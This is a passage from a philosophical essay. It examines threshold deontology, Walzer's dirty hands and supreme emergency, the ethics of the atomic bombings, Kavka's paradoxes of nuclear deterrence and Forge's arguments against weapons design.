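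Ellis thinks the underlying problem is that the wrongness of murder and the badness of deaths are incommensurable: they have no common measure. He contrasts this with speeding, where the risks can be compared. Speed limits exist to protect life, so when a driver breaks one to get a heart patient to hospital, we can weigh the risk he causes against the risk he reduces. But a deontologist doesn't think the ban on murder exists to reduce deaths. If she can't compare the wrongness of murder with the badness of deaths, she faces a dilemma with no answer. If the constraint outweighs any number of deaths, she is an absolutist. To have a threshold, she has to let deaths outweigh the wrongness of murder, and Ellis doesn't see how they can.

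People often compare things for which they have no common measure. A violinist might refuse to give up playing for an extra hundred pounds a year but agree to do it for ten million, even though she couldn't name the sum at which she would change her mind. Neither choice is arbitrary. Consequentialists who value more than one thing are in the same position. G. E. Moore had no formula for how much beauty would make up for a given amount of pain, but he would not have concluded from this that beauty was worthless. Anyone who insists that a deontologist measure the wrongness of murder in deaths is assuming that deaths are what make it wrong, which the deontologist denies.

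A threshold deontologist must still explain why the threshold lies roughly where she puts it. Otherwise she is open to the charge, which Michael Moore takes up in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), that she added it only to save her theory from counterexamples. Ellis suggests setting thresholds the way the law does. Legislators choose a voting age from a range that is sensible given the law's purpose, and nobody minds that the exact age is arbitrary. We could set moral thresholds the same way if morality had a purpose, as laws do. Most deontologists will find that unacceptable, because the ban on murder would then depend on what it achieves.

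The problem in Larry Alexander's best-known example is harder to attribute to a vague threshold. Suppose an interrogator may torture an innocent man only if doing so would save at least 1,000 people, and 999 are in danger. If she pulls one more person into danger, she may then torture the man and save all 1,000. A deontologist can refuse to count people whom the interrogator endangers on purpose, but the 999 would still have reason to hope that a stranger wandered into danger by accident.

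It is also unclear what happens above the threshold. Suppose torturing one man will save 1,000 people, and torturing a second man will save one more. If only consequences matter once 1,000 lives are at stake, the interrogator should torture both men, since a death is worse than a period of torture. If the second man's claim not to be tortured keeps its normal weight, she should stop after the first. The second answer is much more attractive, but it implies that the constraint still applies above the threshold.

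### Huemer's two dials

In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, the American philosopher Michael Huemer (2009) found a problem for both absolute and threshold constraints. He begins with a principle he calls Weak Deontology, which says that at least one way of harming a person is wrong even when it would produce a greater but comparable benefit for others. The word "comparable" excludes catastrophes, so it makes no difference whether the constraint has a threshold.

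Mary works in a prison where two innocent men, A and B, are strapped to machines that give them painful electric shocks. She can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. The first increases A's pain and reduces B's by twice as much. The second increases B's pain and reduces A's by twice as much. If both men start at level 3, turning one dial after the other has these results:

| | A's pain | B's pain |
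|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 |
| After the first dial | 4 | 1 |
| After the second dial | 2 | 2 |

Weak Deontology seems to imply that Mary would be wrong to turn the first dial, because she would hurt A to help B, and wrong to turn the second, because she would hurt B to help A. But turning both leaves each man in less pain and harms nobody else, so it can hardly be wrong.

Huemer derives a contradiction from this using a principle he calls Two Wrongs. If it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do a second thing *given that one does the first*, then it is wrong to do both. The italicized words are needed for cases like a bomb with two wires, which will explode if Sam cuts either wire alone but will be defused if he cuts both together. Cutting the blue wire is not wrong given that he is cutting the red one, so the principle doesn't forbid him to cut both.

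A deontologist might say that turning both dials is a single act, so the principle doesn't apply to it. Huemer answers with Individuation Independence, the claim that whether someone may behave in a certain way can't depend on whether we count the behaviour as one act or two. He compares this to Galileo's argument against Aristotle's view that heavier things fall faster. If we tie a musket ball to a cannonball, Aristotle's theory predicts that they will fall faster than the cannonball alone if we count them as one object, and slower if we count them as two.

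Both principles are plausible, and neither mentions results, so Huemer isn't begging the question. The deontologist has to deny that one of the turns is wrong, which she can do fairly easily for the first. It would be wrong to turn the first dial and walk away, but A has little to complain about if Mary is certain to turn the second dial a moment later.

The second turn is harder to defend. B is now at level 1 and would like Mary to stop. She can't justify hurting him to compensate A, since someone who has stolen $100 from one man may not steal $50 from another to repay the first. Consent doesn't settle the matter either. Both men would probably agree to the whole procedure, but each might be so indignant at being tortured that he would agree only to the single turn that helped him most. A rule requiring their consent would then forbid a change that both preferred to no change.

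The deontologist might answer that the second turn is permissible because it completes a plan that benefits both men. Huemer thinks this makes the permissibility of the turn depend too much on history. He imagines that Mary finds A at level 4 and B at level 1 and can't remember whether she or another guard hurt A. It seems strange that she should have to find out before she touches the dial. In another version, she turns only the first dial, leaves her job, and happens to meet the same two men in another prison ten years later. Surely having once hurt A doesn't make it permissible for her to hurt B then. Huemer asks why a gap of one second should be different.

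The ten-year case is less damaging than it looks, because Mary never had a plan that was good for both men. History can also matter when nothing visible has changed. For example, an executor who forgets whether she has already paid one heir must find out before she pays the other. The deontologist can therefore keep her constraint if she applies it to whole plans rather than to each turn of a dial. The drawback is that Mary may turn the second dial while a guard who arrives at that moment may not, though B suffers the same either way. Huemer admits that consequentialism also has uncomfortable results, and concludes only that people with strong deontological intuitions should take consequentialism seriously.

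*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* (2026), a blog post on a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk, describes a related case. Three people are shut in suitcases, two on a railway track and one on a bridge above it. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop a train from killing the other two. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so each person has a two-in-three chance of dying if nobody pushes and a one-in-three chance if somebody does. As far as anyone can tell, pushing is in everyone's interest, but deontologists forbid the same act in the footbridge case. They could permit it here because the pusher can justify it to each of the three, but they would then have to explain why it would become wrong if the pusher read the name on the suitcase.

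### Whether a threshold concedes the argument

A deontologist who would torture one man to save a million has accepted that some ends outweigh some bad means, but not that only results can justify an act. Consequentialists sometimes say that she has accepted their principle and disagrees only about how many lives are enough. This switches from the first reading of "the end justifies the means" to the second, as people do when they ask, "You would lie to save a life, wouldn't you?"

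In a later book, written without McNaughton, Rawling explains the difference by the strength of reasons. An absolutist holds that the reason not to kill an innocent person is infinitely strong, while a threshold deontologist holds that it is finite but stronger than the value of the lives would warrant. For the threshold deontologist, the good an act would do is one reason among several, and it outweighs the others if it is large enough. Ross thought about promises in the same way.

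The distinction is real, but it may make no difference to what people do. A woman who counts her own killings as ten times worse than other people's will refuse to kill to prevent five murders but agree to kill to prevent eleven, as if she had a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the sliding-scale version may always give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that uses such weights. The two views would still differ on why she should refuse, which is the subject of the dispute over ends and means.

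Accepting a threshold weakens some of the arguments for constraints. If the sixth stranger has a worth that nobody may trade against other lives, it is hard to see why a million lives should be an exception. A deontologist who relies on Kamm's idea of inviolability has to say that people are inviolable only up to a point. A threshold fits more easily with the simpler claim that the stranger has a strong complaint against being killed, because a strong complaint can still be outweighed.

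Even if his complaint is outweighed, it may not disappear. Ross thought that a man who rightly breaks a promise still owes something to the person he let down. Political writers have made a much stronger claim about leaders who rightly do terrible things.

### Weber's two ethics

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919, the German sociologist Max Weber contrasted an ethic of conviction (also translated as an "ethic of ultimate ends") with an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows the first "does rightly and leaves the results with the Lord", while someone who follows the second answers for the foreseeable results of his actions. Weber thought that politics depends on violence, so people who care only about the purity of their own acts should not become politicians.

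The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* argues that this contrast is too stark. An absolutist who refuses to torture can care a great deal about consequences in every decision that doesn't involve torture, and a threshold deontologist cares about consequences, but not only about them. Weber admired the mature politician who feels responsible for the results and still reaches a point where he says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." But Weber didn't say where that point is, which is the threshold problem in reverse.

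Weber is right that people who take office acquire duties to those who depend on them. It doesn't follow that these duties override all others. A debt collector also has a duty to get results for his client, but he may not torture the debtor.

### Dirty hands

Michael Walzer thought that a politician can do the right thing and still be guilty of a wrong. In *Political Action* (1973), he named this problem after Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, in which a Communist leader asks, "Do you think you can govern innocently?"

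In Walzer's milder example, a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest ward boss. In the other, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. He flies to the colony to negotiate and learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within 24 hours. His officials have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings.

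Walzer thinks the politician was right to give the order, but that he committed a crime and should know it. He should feel guilt and not only the regret of a soldier who is sad about killing in a just war but doesn't believe he did wrong, because he has done something he rightly condemned in his campaign. Walzer writes that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him", meaning that his guilt shows he is still a moral man.

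Utilitarians have a simpler account. If the torture was right, the politician has nothing to feel guilty about, though his guilt may be useful because it makes people slow to break good rules. Walzer objects that someone who comes to believe he is innocent, and that his guilt is only a useful habit, will tend to stop feeling it. The utilitarian is also encouraging an innocent man to suffer. Armies sometimes load a few of a firing squad's rifles with blanks so that no soldier can be sure he killed anyone. If the execution is justified, we should be glad that the trick comforts the soldiers. But we would doubt the seriousness of a soldier who was comforted by the trick when he believed the prisoner was innocent and took part for some overriding reason.

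This is good evidence that people treat guilt as a response to wrongdoing, but it doesn't show that the politician has done wrong. The philosopher Kai Nielsen replied that the politician had chosen the lesser of two evils, and that feeling guilty is different from being guilty. He called the idea "a conceptual confusion", because if ordering the torture was right, it can't also have been wrong.

Defenders can escape the contradiction by saying that morality forbade the torture but political necessity overrode morality. This is coherent, but they have to explain why anything should override morality, and why saving the people in the buildings wasn't itself a moral reason. It seems better to distinguish doing the wrong thing from wronging someone. The politician may have done the right thing, all things considered, while wronging the prisoner, who has a claim to an apology and compensation.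 Nozick suggested that breaking a rule for good reasons may leave a duty of this sort.

That version is easy to believe, but Walzer also thought that a leader with dirty hands should be punished, as people who practise civil disobedience accept punishment for breaking the law. He was drawn to the view in a play by Albert Camus, whose heroes kill for the revolution in Tsarist Russia and willingly go to the scaffold for it, though he thought the play exaggerated a sensible idea. Chappell would also imprison an official who tortured to save millions, but only to discourage false claims of emergency, whereas Walzer would punish him for the wrong he did. It is hard to see how the official could deserve punishment if he had no better choice, particularly if the citizens punishing him wanted him to give the order. Walzer partly admits this when he says that we can't punish such leaders without getting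 our own hands dirty.

### Supreme emergency

In 1973 Walzer thought it was "often right" to get one's hands dirty in politics, even when the stakes were far below catastrophe, as when a candidate bribes a ward boss to win an election. He later became much stricter. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a political community may attack innocent civilians only in a supreme emergency, when it faces imminent destruction and has no other defence. He thought Britain was in this position early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed likely, and that this justified bombing German cities even though killing the people in them was gravely immoral. He considered the bombing unjustified once the danger had receded, and he also condemned the atomic attacks on Japan.

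Walzer called this a "utilitarianism of extremity" that replaces respect for rights when disaster is close. It resembles a very high threshold, but he set the threshold by the kind of disaster, not the number of deaths. This is less arbitrary than a figure like 1,000 deaths, provided the destruction of a community really is a different kind of evil from the deaths of many individuals.

Walzer accepted that a person may not kill innocent bystanders even to save her own life, but he had trouble explaining why a community may. He wrote that he wasn't sure he could do so without giving communal life "a kind of transcendence" that he didn't believe it had. He also didn't separate two dangers, the massacre of a community's members and the loss of its way of life. Even if preventing a massacre could justify killing thousands of children, it is much less clear that avoiding foreign occupation could.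 Occupation can be terrible, but conquered peoples have often survived it and adapted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also accuses Walzer of favouring states. If a community's survival can justify attacking civilians, a stateless people facing destruction should be able to use the same argument. Walzer at first dismissed terrorists' claims to have no alternative as a pretence, though he had accepted a similar claim from the British government. He later allowed that terrorism might be justified against oppression that was "genocidal in character". But a Nazi victory would probably not have meant genocide for the British, so he was asking more of stateless groups than of Britain.

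Michael Walzer could hold states and armed movements to the same standard for when they may attack civilians. If he keeps the looser one, many armed movements will say they meet it. If he requires the threat of genocide from everyone, he may have to condemn the British bombing he used to explain the idea. The stricter standard is easier to defend because it makes the exception depend on saving people from slaughter, whether or not they have a state. But frightened leaders would still have to decide whether their own people were about to be destroyed. The philosopher Henry Shue, who once accepted that torture might be permissible in an extreme case, later called such cases "dreamland" because real officials hardly ever know as much as the officials in the examples.

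## Nuclear weapons: using them and threatening to use them

The officials who decided to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 knew the bombs would kill a great many civilians, but they could only guess how long Japan would keep fighting otherwise.

Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, supervised the atomic project and recommended using the bomb. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947), he argued that every alternative would have killed more people, a defence that people still repeat. According to History News Network, officials arranged the article to quieten growing criticism, and McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of it.

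### Stimson's defence

In July 1945 Japan still had about five million men under arms and showed no sign of accepting unconditional surrender. The Americans planned to tighten the blockade, bomb more heavily, and invade the southern island of Kyushu on 1 November and the main island in the spring. Stimson wrote that his advisers expected these operations to leave over a million American troops dead or wounded, and to cause many more Japanese casualties. He thought that only a tremendous shock would make the Emperor and his advisers give in, and that it would spare far more people on both sides than it killed. He accepted that the bombs had killed over a hundred thousand people and called using them "our least abhorrent choice".

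His advisers had considered giving Japan a detailed warning or exploding a bomb over an uninhabited area. They rejected both ideas because the bomb might not go off and because they had very few to spare.

A consequentialist can accept this reasoning if the figures are right, but Stimson was not a strict consequentialist. He said his chief purpose was to win with as few deaths as possible in his own armies, whereas a consequentialist would count a Japanese child's life as equal to an American soldier's. He also removed Kyoto from the target list, despite its military importance, because it was a shrine of Japanese art and culture. A deontologist may ask why he did not treat the presence of children as a reason to spare a city too.

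### How many lives the bombs saved

Historians have challenged Stimson's estimate of a million casualties. Inkstick's *What Oppenheimer Misses About the Decision to Drop the Bomb* cites military planners who estimated before Hiroshima that the largest invasion plan would leave 46,000 Americans dead and 170,000 wounded, a total of about a fifth of Stimson's figure.

Some critics concluded that Stimson and President Truman had invented the higher numbers after the war. The historian D. M. Giangreco disputes this in *Did Truman Need to Drop the Bomb?* (American Heritage). He found that Truman had received a memorandum from former President Herbert Hoover warning that an invasion could cost 500,000 to a million American *lives*, and had asked his senior advisers for written comments on it. But *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of the original documents,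 notes that an army planner derided Hoover's figure. Truman may therefore have sincerely feared enormous losses, which affects how much we should blame him, but his fear doesn't show that such losses were likely.

A bigger problem for the defence is that the invasion was still twelve weeks away. In a survey of the research summarised in the Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima at 60*, the historian J. Samuel Walker concluded that Japan's leaders were not ready to surrender on 6 August but might well have done so before November. On his view, the bomb was needed to end the war as early as possible, which saved perhaps several thousand American lives, but it was probably not needed to avoid an invasion.

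If those were the only lives at stake, the bombings killed far more people than they saved, but people were also dying elsewhere. *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History* (Bernstein, 2023) cites estimates that the war was killing about 100,000 people a week, many of them civilians on the Asian mainland. At that rate, eleven more weeks of war would have killed 1.1 million. Even if the two bombs killed 200,000 people, roughly twice Stimson's figure, they would have saved lives overall if they shortened the war by more than two weeks. The consequentialist defence can therefore succeed without the estimate of a million casualties.

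The bombings still have to meet Bentham's third condition, that no other way of reaching the end would have done less evil. Stimson himself had suggested another way on 2 July, when he advised Truman to warn Japan and add that it might keep a constitutional monarchy under its existing dynasty. He thought this would "substantially add to the chances of acceptance". The Allies' ultimatum of 26 July did not mention the Emperor, and Japan rejected it. After the bombings Japan offered to surrender with a reservation about the Emperor's sovereignty, and the Allies' reply implicitly recognised his position.

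Nobody knows whether the offer would have worked in July. The Japanese historian Sadao Asada thinks it took the Hiroshima bomb to make Japan's leaders face defeat. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet Union's entry into the war the same week. Bernstein thinks that changing the terms and waiting for the Soviets, while the blockade and ordinary bombing continued, might well have produced a surrender before November. Several American commanders later called the atomic bombings unnecessary, but Bernstein found no good evidence that the best known of them had objected before Hiroshima. Their opinions are also poor evidence of what Japan's leaders would have done.

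But the Allies were about to issue an ultimatum anyway, so they could have included the promise without delaying anything. Some objected that lenient terms would look like weakness, and a former Secretary of State had called Hoover's version an "appeasement proposal". That may be a reason against the promise, but Stimson could hardly use it, since he had recommended the promise himself. A consequentialist should also ask for a separate defence of Nagasaki, which the Americans bombed three days after Hiroshima. Stimson answered that a second bomb made Japan fear many more, but he didn't show that pausing for a week first would have failed.

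### Anscombe and Truman's degree

Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Oxford's 1956 proposal to give Truman an honorary degree and explained why in a pamphlet, *Mr. Truman's Degree* (Anscombe, 1956). She held that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to one's ends is always murder. By "innocent" she meant people who are neither fighting nor supplying the fighters with the means to fight, whether or not they are blameless. In this sense a farmer is innocent even if soldiers may eat his wheat, but a conscript is not, even when he is asleep in his camp.

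Anscombe was not a pacifist. She accepted that a state may order its soldiers to kill, and that a careful attack on a munitions factory need not be murder even if it is certain to kill some civilians. She thought pacifism did harm, because people who half believe that all killing in war is wicked, but mean to fight anyway, decide that they may as well go "the whole hog".

The records that Burr collected make it hard to believe that the civilians in Hiroshima and Nagasaki died as a side effect of attacks on military targets. Stimson might have replied that they did, because Hiroshima was an army headquarters and Nagasaki a port full of war industry. But the committee advising him wanted the "greatest psychological effect" and agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. If the committee had only wanted to destroy the plant, the houses would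 have been a reason to look for another target.

Anscombe conceded that the bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, "given the conditions". But the Allies had created those conditions by demanding unconditional surrender, which she called "the root of all evil". *Deterrence and Deontology* (McMahan, 1985) reports how the philosopher Anthony Kenny later developed this point. He argued that a country going to war has to say what wrong it is fighting to put right. This also establishes when it ought to stop, which is once the wrong has been put right and it has any guarantees it needs that the enemy will keep to the terms. It therefore has no right to insist on unconditional surrender.

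Stimson wrote that Japan's tentative peace proposals would have let it keep important conquered territory, and that lasting peace required the complete destruction of its military power. This is a good reason for rejecting Japan's terms, but not for refusing to offer strict Allied terms, such as disarmament and withdrawal from every conquered country.

Each writer assumes something the other denies. Stimson compares the deaths on each side and treats the comparison as decisive, which it is only if nothing else about the killing matters. He adds that nobody in his position could have failed to use the bomb and "afterwards looked his countrymen in the face". That is a strong reason to try to save his countrymen, but it doesn't show what he was entitled to do to other people in order to save them.

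Anscombe relies on the word "murder", one of the names Bentham considered question-begging. She says her use of it is generally accepted, but a defender of the bombing will either refuse to call it murder or deny that murder is always wrong. She mocks opponents who ask whether she would boil one baby to save a million people, but she doesn't answer them.

Anscombe's argument about unconditional surrender doesn't beg the question, because anyone who counts lives has to consider whether offering Japan better terms would have saved more of them. But for the same reason, it can't support an absolute ban. If Japan had refused every reasonable offer, she would still have condemned the bombing, and the ban would have been her only argument against it.

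An example would have served her better. Suppose the Allies had held the people of Hiroshima prisoner, and could have shocked Japan into surrendering by filming soldiers as they shot every prisoner dead. Many people who defend the bombing would refuse to do this, though the deaths and the benefits would be the same. Part of their refusal may be a reaction to killing at close range, as in the footbridge case. Even so, if they think the shooting would have been impermissible, they have to explain why the bombing was permissible.

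### The wrong of intending a wrong

Most people who have defended nuclear weapons since 1945 hope nobody will ever use them again. They defend nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the threat works, it kills nobody. But a country that makes such a threat has to be ready to destroy enemy cities after its own have been destroyed, even though doing so would kill millions of civilians and save no one.

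McMahan sets out what he calls the Deontologist's Argument against deterrence. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a country must threaten for deterrence to work. It is also wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do something wrong. Deterrence requires a conditional intention to use the weapons in those ways, so it is wrong even if it succeeds.

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, called the premise about intentions the Wrongful Intentions Principle. He found that philosophers had hardly ever questioned it, and it is easy to see why. Suppose a man sets out to murder his neighbour, but the neighbour dies of a heart attack first. We think the man is as bad as a murderer. Now suppose he intends to kill the neighbour only if he is insulted again, and the neighbour happens to stay polite. The man is still nearly as bad.

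### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka then described a case in which the principle seems to give the wrong answer. A country will probably suffer a terrible and unjust attack unless it really intends to retaliate against innocent people. That intention would very likely prevent the attack. The retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less, and if the attack came, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

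Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would kill 50 million people and has a 10 per cent probability if the country makes no threat. The expected loss is 5 million lives. A sincere threat cuts the probability to 0.1 per cent. If the threat fails, the attack and the retaliation together will kill 100 million people, so the expected loss is 100,000 lives. Forming the intention to retaliate therefore saves 4.9 million lives on average, although carrying it out would kill another 50 million people and save none.

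Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention to do something that would be wrong. He argued that the Wrongful Intentions Principle leaves out an intention's own effects on other people. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, because it seldom has any other important effect. Unlike a murderer, who forms his intention because he wants his victim dead, the leader of the threatened country forms hers so that she will never have to act on it, and she may dread retaliating.

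This is a strong objection, because the examples that make the principle convincing all involve people who want to do the wrong act, or are at least willing to do it for its own sake. A defender of the principle can reply that the leader has still committed herself to killing millions if deterrence fails, however much she hopes it won't.

Kavka's second paradox is that a good and rational leader can't form the intention to retaliate. She knows that if an attack comes, she will have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If she ignores those reasons, she isn't good, and if she accepts them but is disposed to retaliate anyway, she isn't rational. She may promise herself that she will retaliate, but she won't believe the promise. Kavka described such a person as a captive "in the prison of his own virtue". Forming the intention is still the right thing to do, and a vengeful leader could do it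 easily.

The good leader might hand control to someone eager for revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. If she can do neither, she may have to turn herself into someone who would retaliate, perhaps through re-education. So Kavka's third paradox is that it can be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself. Thomas Nagel had argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice her moral integrity, because if the act is justified she keeps her integrity by doing it. Kavka answered that a person can also lose her virtue by starting a process that later makes her worse, and that starting it need not be wrong.

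Kavka imagined three people in this position. The first refuses to corrupt himself, and we suspect he cares too much about his own purity. The second corrupts himself, and we wonder how good he was to begin with. The third sincerely tries to but fails, and Kavka thought we admire him most.

To avoid assuming consequentialism, Kavka assumed only that we should do the most useful act when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, and the act carries at most a small risk of our doing something inherently evil. Someone who thinks killing the innocent is always wrong can accept this, since forming an intention kills nobody. But someone who thinks even *intending* such a killing is always wrong can't accept it, and Kavka's argument gives that person no reason to change her mind. Consequentialists have less trouble with the argument, because they are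 used to the idea that people may do more good by becoming worse consequentialists.

They can still oppose deterrence in practice. In *Devil's Bargains*, David Lewis praised Kavka for separating the paradoxical cases from the rest, and pointed out that forming the intention might be wrong for independent reasons, for example because it is too risky or unlikely to succeed.

### Bluffing

A government might try to escape the problem by threatening to retaliate while secretly intending not to. Kavka admitted that bluffing would usually be a promising choice, so few real situations would fit his description exactly. But he noted that writers on strategy often say nuclear deterrence works only if the country really intends to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff.

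McMahan thinks no democracy could base its nuclear deterrent on a bluff. Even if the president had privately decided never to fire, the officers below him would have to be willing to obey an order to fire, and the armed forces would have to choose and train them for it. A politician also couldn't run for office on a promise to bluff. Citizens who vote for deterrence are therefore authorising somebody to intend to fire.

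McMahan nevertheless rejects the Deontologist's Argument, and he invents two countries to show why. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if anyone attacks them. Incertia's leaders have scruples about intending this, so they keep their weapons but avoid deciding what they would do. Their enemies sense the hesitation and are more likely to attack. If Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and a 90 per cent chance of retaliating if it is, the chance that it will use its weapons is 0.9 per cent. If the figures for Incertia are 5 per cent and 40 per cent, its chance is higher, at 2 per cent, even though only Sinceria's leaders have the forbidden intention.

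In another of McMahan's cases, a head of state is bluffing and is certain never to fire. Only she can release the weapons, but her officers don't know she is bluffing and intend to obey her. The Deontologist's Argument implies that her policy is wrong because of what the officers intend, although there is no chance that anyone will use the weapons and the bluff will probably save millions of lives. McMahan thinks she has a duty to bluff.

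These cases show that the intention can't be the only thing wrong with deterrence. McMahan also argues, less convincingly, that if using nuclear weapons and intending to use them are both absolutely forbidden, they must be equally wrong, which is absurd. An absolutist can hold that all murder is absolutely forbidden and still think it worse to murder a hundred people than one.

McMahan would replace the principle about intentions with one about risk, which says that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy under which others might do it in our name. This explains why Incertia's policy is no better than Sinceria's. The argument is still deontological, because it concerns what we may do and not only what happens. But McMahan doesn't treat the principle as absolute, so a defender of deterrence can reply that giving up the weapons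 would be even more dangerous.

### Renouncing the weapons whatever the outcome

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, the Catholic scholars Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987) refused to let the outcome decide whether nuclear deterrence was right. They began from two demands of what they called common morality, which, as The New York Review of Books quotes them, "requires the West to oppose the Soviets" and also "excludes the intent to kill innocents". These demands conflict if only a nuclear threat can hold the Soviets back. However, a duty to oppose an enemy need not extend to every means, while a ban on intending to kill the innocent, if absolute, allows no exceptions. Someone who accepts both the limited duty and the absolute ban has to give up the weapons.

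Finnis and his colleagues rejected four ways of avoiding this conclusion: that deterrence could be a bluff, a threat against military targets alone, the lesser evil, or a step towards disarmament. McMahan's article helps explain why the threat can't be purely military. A small strike on a remote base might spare civilians, but the threat of one frightens an enemy mainly because the war might then spread to cities.

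Their position is more consistent than that of the American Catholic bishops, who said in 1983 that nobody may intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterrence. The bishops nevertheless gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" and declined to call for unilateral nuclear disarmament. McMahan points out that they would never have given such acceptance to burning cities, so they can't have thought the intention as bad as the act. A defender could say that a country may need time to withdraw safely from a policy it should never have adopted. But then how long it may keep the forbidden intention depends partly on the consequences.

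Finnis and his colleagues avoided that inconsistency by accepting that disarmament might leave the West at the mercy of the Soviet Union. A consequentialist will find that outcome intolerable, and their argument gives her little reason to accept it, because she doubts that any intention is wrong apart from its effects. Kavka's example is also a problem for them, since it suggests that even someone who would never kill the innocent might have reason to form the intention to do so.

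The Catholic Church has since moved closer to their conclusion. In Hiroshima in 2019, Pope Francis called it immoral to possess nuclear weapons as well as to use them. The Vatican had already ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. Its members promise never to use, threaten to use or possess nuclear weapons.

The treaty's preamble warns of explosions caused by accident or miscalculation, which could happen whatever anyone intends, so the treaty's supporters don't need the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Their case is close to McMahan's argument about risk. Governments that rely on deterrence answer that another great war would be more likely without it. Neither side has a record of past nuclear wars to check its forecasts against, whereas the head of the relief agency could check hers against her earlier convoys.

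## Designing weapons

John Forge, a philosopher of science in Sydney, thinks that weapons designers act wrongly, even though they usually kill nobody themselves and may be dead long before anyone misuses their work. He thinks so even when they are working for an excellent end, such as defending their country against a brutal invader.

### Forge's argument

Forge starts from the principle that harming people is wrong without a justification, and that only preventing at least as much harm can justify it. He applies the same principle to providing the means to harm. A shopkeeper who sells a gun to a man in a rage hasn't shot anybody, but she still needs a good reason for selling it.

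In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), an exchange with the military ethicist Jai Galliott, Forge explains why weapons differ from other dangerous things. An artefact's primary purpose is what it is designed to do, which for a rifle is to kill or injure. A guard may stop an attack just by pointing a rifle, but only because it could kill. Forge calls such deterrence a derivative purpose because it depends on the primary one. A designer therefore can't avoid the principle by saying she meant her rifle only to keep the peace.

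She might say instead that she designs only defensive weapons. Forge (2004) argued in *The Morality of weapons research* that no weapon is inherently defensive. An anti-aircraft missile, for example, can protect a city from bombers, but it can also protect an invading army from the defending country's air force.

Forge then distinguishes a weapon from its design. He thinks Soviet factories were entirely justified in building T-34 tanks to fight the Germans. But a design is a set of instructions that other people can follow for decades. The Soviet army later used tanks of the same design to crush an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and a revolution in Hungary in 1956. Paul Mauser designed a carbine in 1898, and more than forty years later German killing squads carried it as they murdered at least a million people in the occupied Soviet Union. No designer can foresee all the uses of her work,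 so she can never have good reason to believe they will all be justified. Forge concludes that a moral person will not do weapons research.

Forge does not assume pacifism. In his 2019 book on designing weapons, he accepts that individuals and states may defend themselves. In his 2004 paper, he says that the duty not to provide the means to harm is not absolute. It allows an exception if there is a strong assurance that people will use the results only as a just means in a just cause. But if no designer can ever have that assurance, the exception never applies, and the duty forbids everything an absolute one would.

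### Defence, deterrence and other people's choices

Forge's conclusion depends on a stricter principle than the one he states. Suppose a new tank saves 100,000 people from an invader, and unjust governments later use the same design to kill 5,000. The design has prevented far more harm than it caused, which is all his principle requires. To condemn it, Forge needs a rule that *every* use must be justified. He can correctly reply that the designer doesn't know these totals in advance, but she also doesn't know that the later uses will do more harm than the rescue prevents, and a country facing invasion can reasonably give more weight to the danger it can see.

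The argument that weapons are needed for defence is stronger than Forge allows. Factories couldn't have built the T-34 tank unless someone had designed it, so if they were right to build it, they were relying on work that Forge thinks nobody should have done. He says it would be good if everyone agreed to ban a kind of weapon, because then nobody would have it. But if only scrupulous designers refuse, the new weapons will go to governments whose designers have no scruples.

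Deterrence raises the same difficulty. Forge accepts that deterring harm could justify making weapons, but he denies that it can justify designing them, because an aggressor may later use the design. A designer could answer that if she refuses, her country will have nothing to deter that aggressor with.

Forge argues that someone who refuses to design a weapon is not to blame for what happens as a result, because in his moral system failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy. Consequentialists reject this, and so would a deontologist like Ross, who thought we have a duty to do good to others. Forge therefore begs the question against anyone who believes that people with rare skills have some duty to use them to protect others. Galliott believes they do, and that they may have to design weapons with better safeguards, such as a missile that aborts its strike when it recognises the Red Cross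 symbol. Henschke, in *Weapons for pacifism*, suggests that there may even be a duty to design "pacifist" weapons, and considers space-based missile defences as a candidate. A shield that destroys only missiles is a hard case for Forge, because its primary purpose isn't to harm people. But it isn't inherently defensive, because it could also let its owner attack others without fear of retaliation.

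Designers often say that the people who use a weapon are responsible for what they do with it. Galliott adds that cars kill people too, and we regulate cars without condemning the engineers who design them. Forge reasonably replies that cars are not made for killing. He concedes that Mauser is not responsible for the massacres, and thinks a designer is responsible for particular killings only if she had reason to expect her weapon to be used in that conflict. But he holds her responsible in every case for having provided a means to kill. This limit is sensible, but it makes the wrong in designing a weapon mostly a matter of risk, and people may often take serious risks with other people's lives when enough depends on it, as ambulance drivers do every day.

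### George the chemist

Galliott also warns that if responsible designers withdraw, a less reputable manufacturer may take over. Bernard Williams (1973) examined this kind of reasoning in *A critique of utilitarianism*, using an example that philosophers still discuss.

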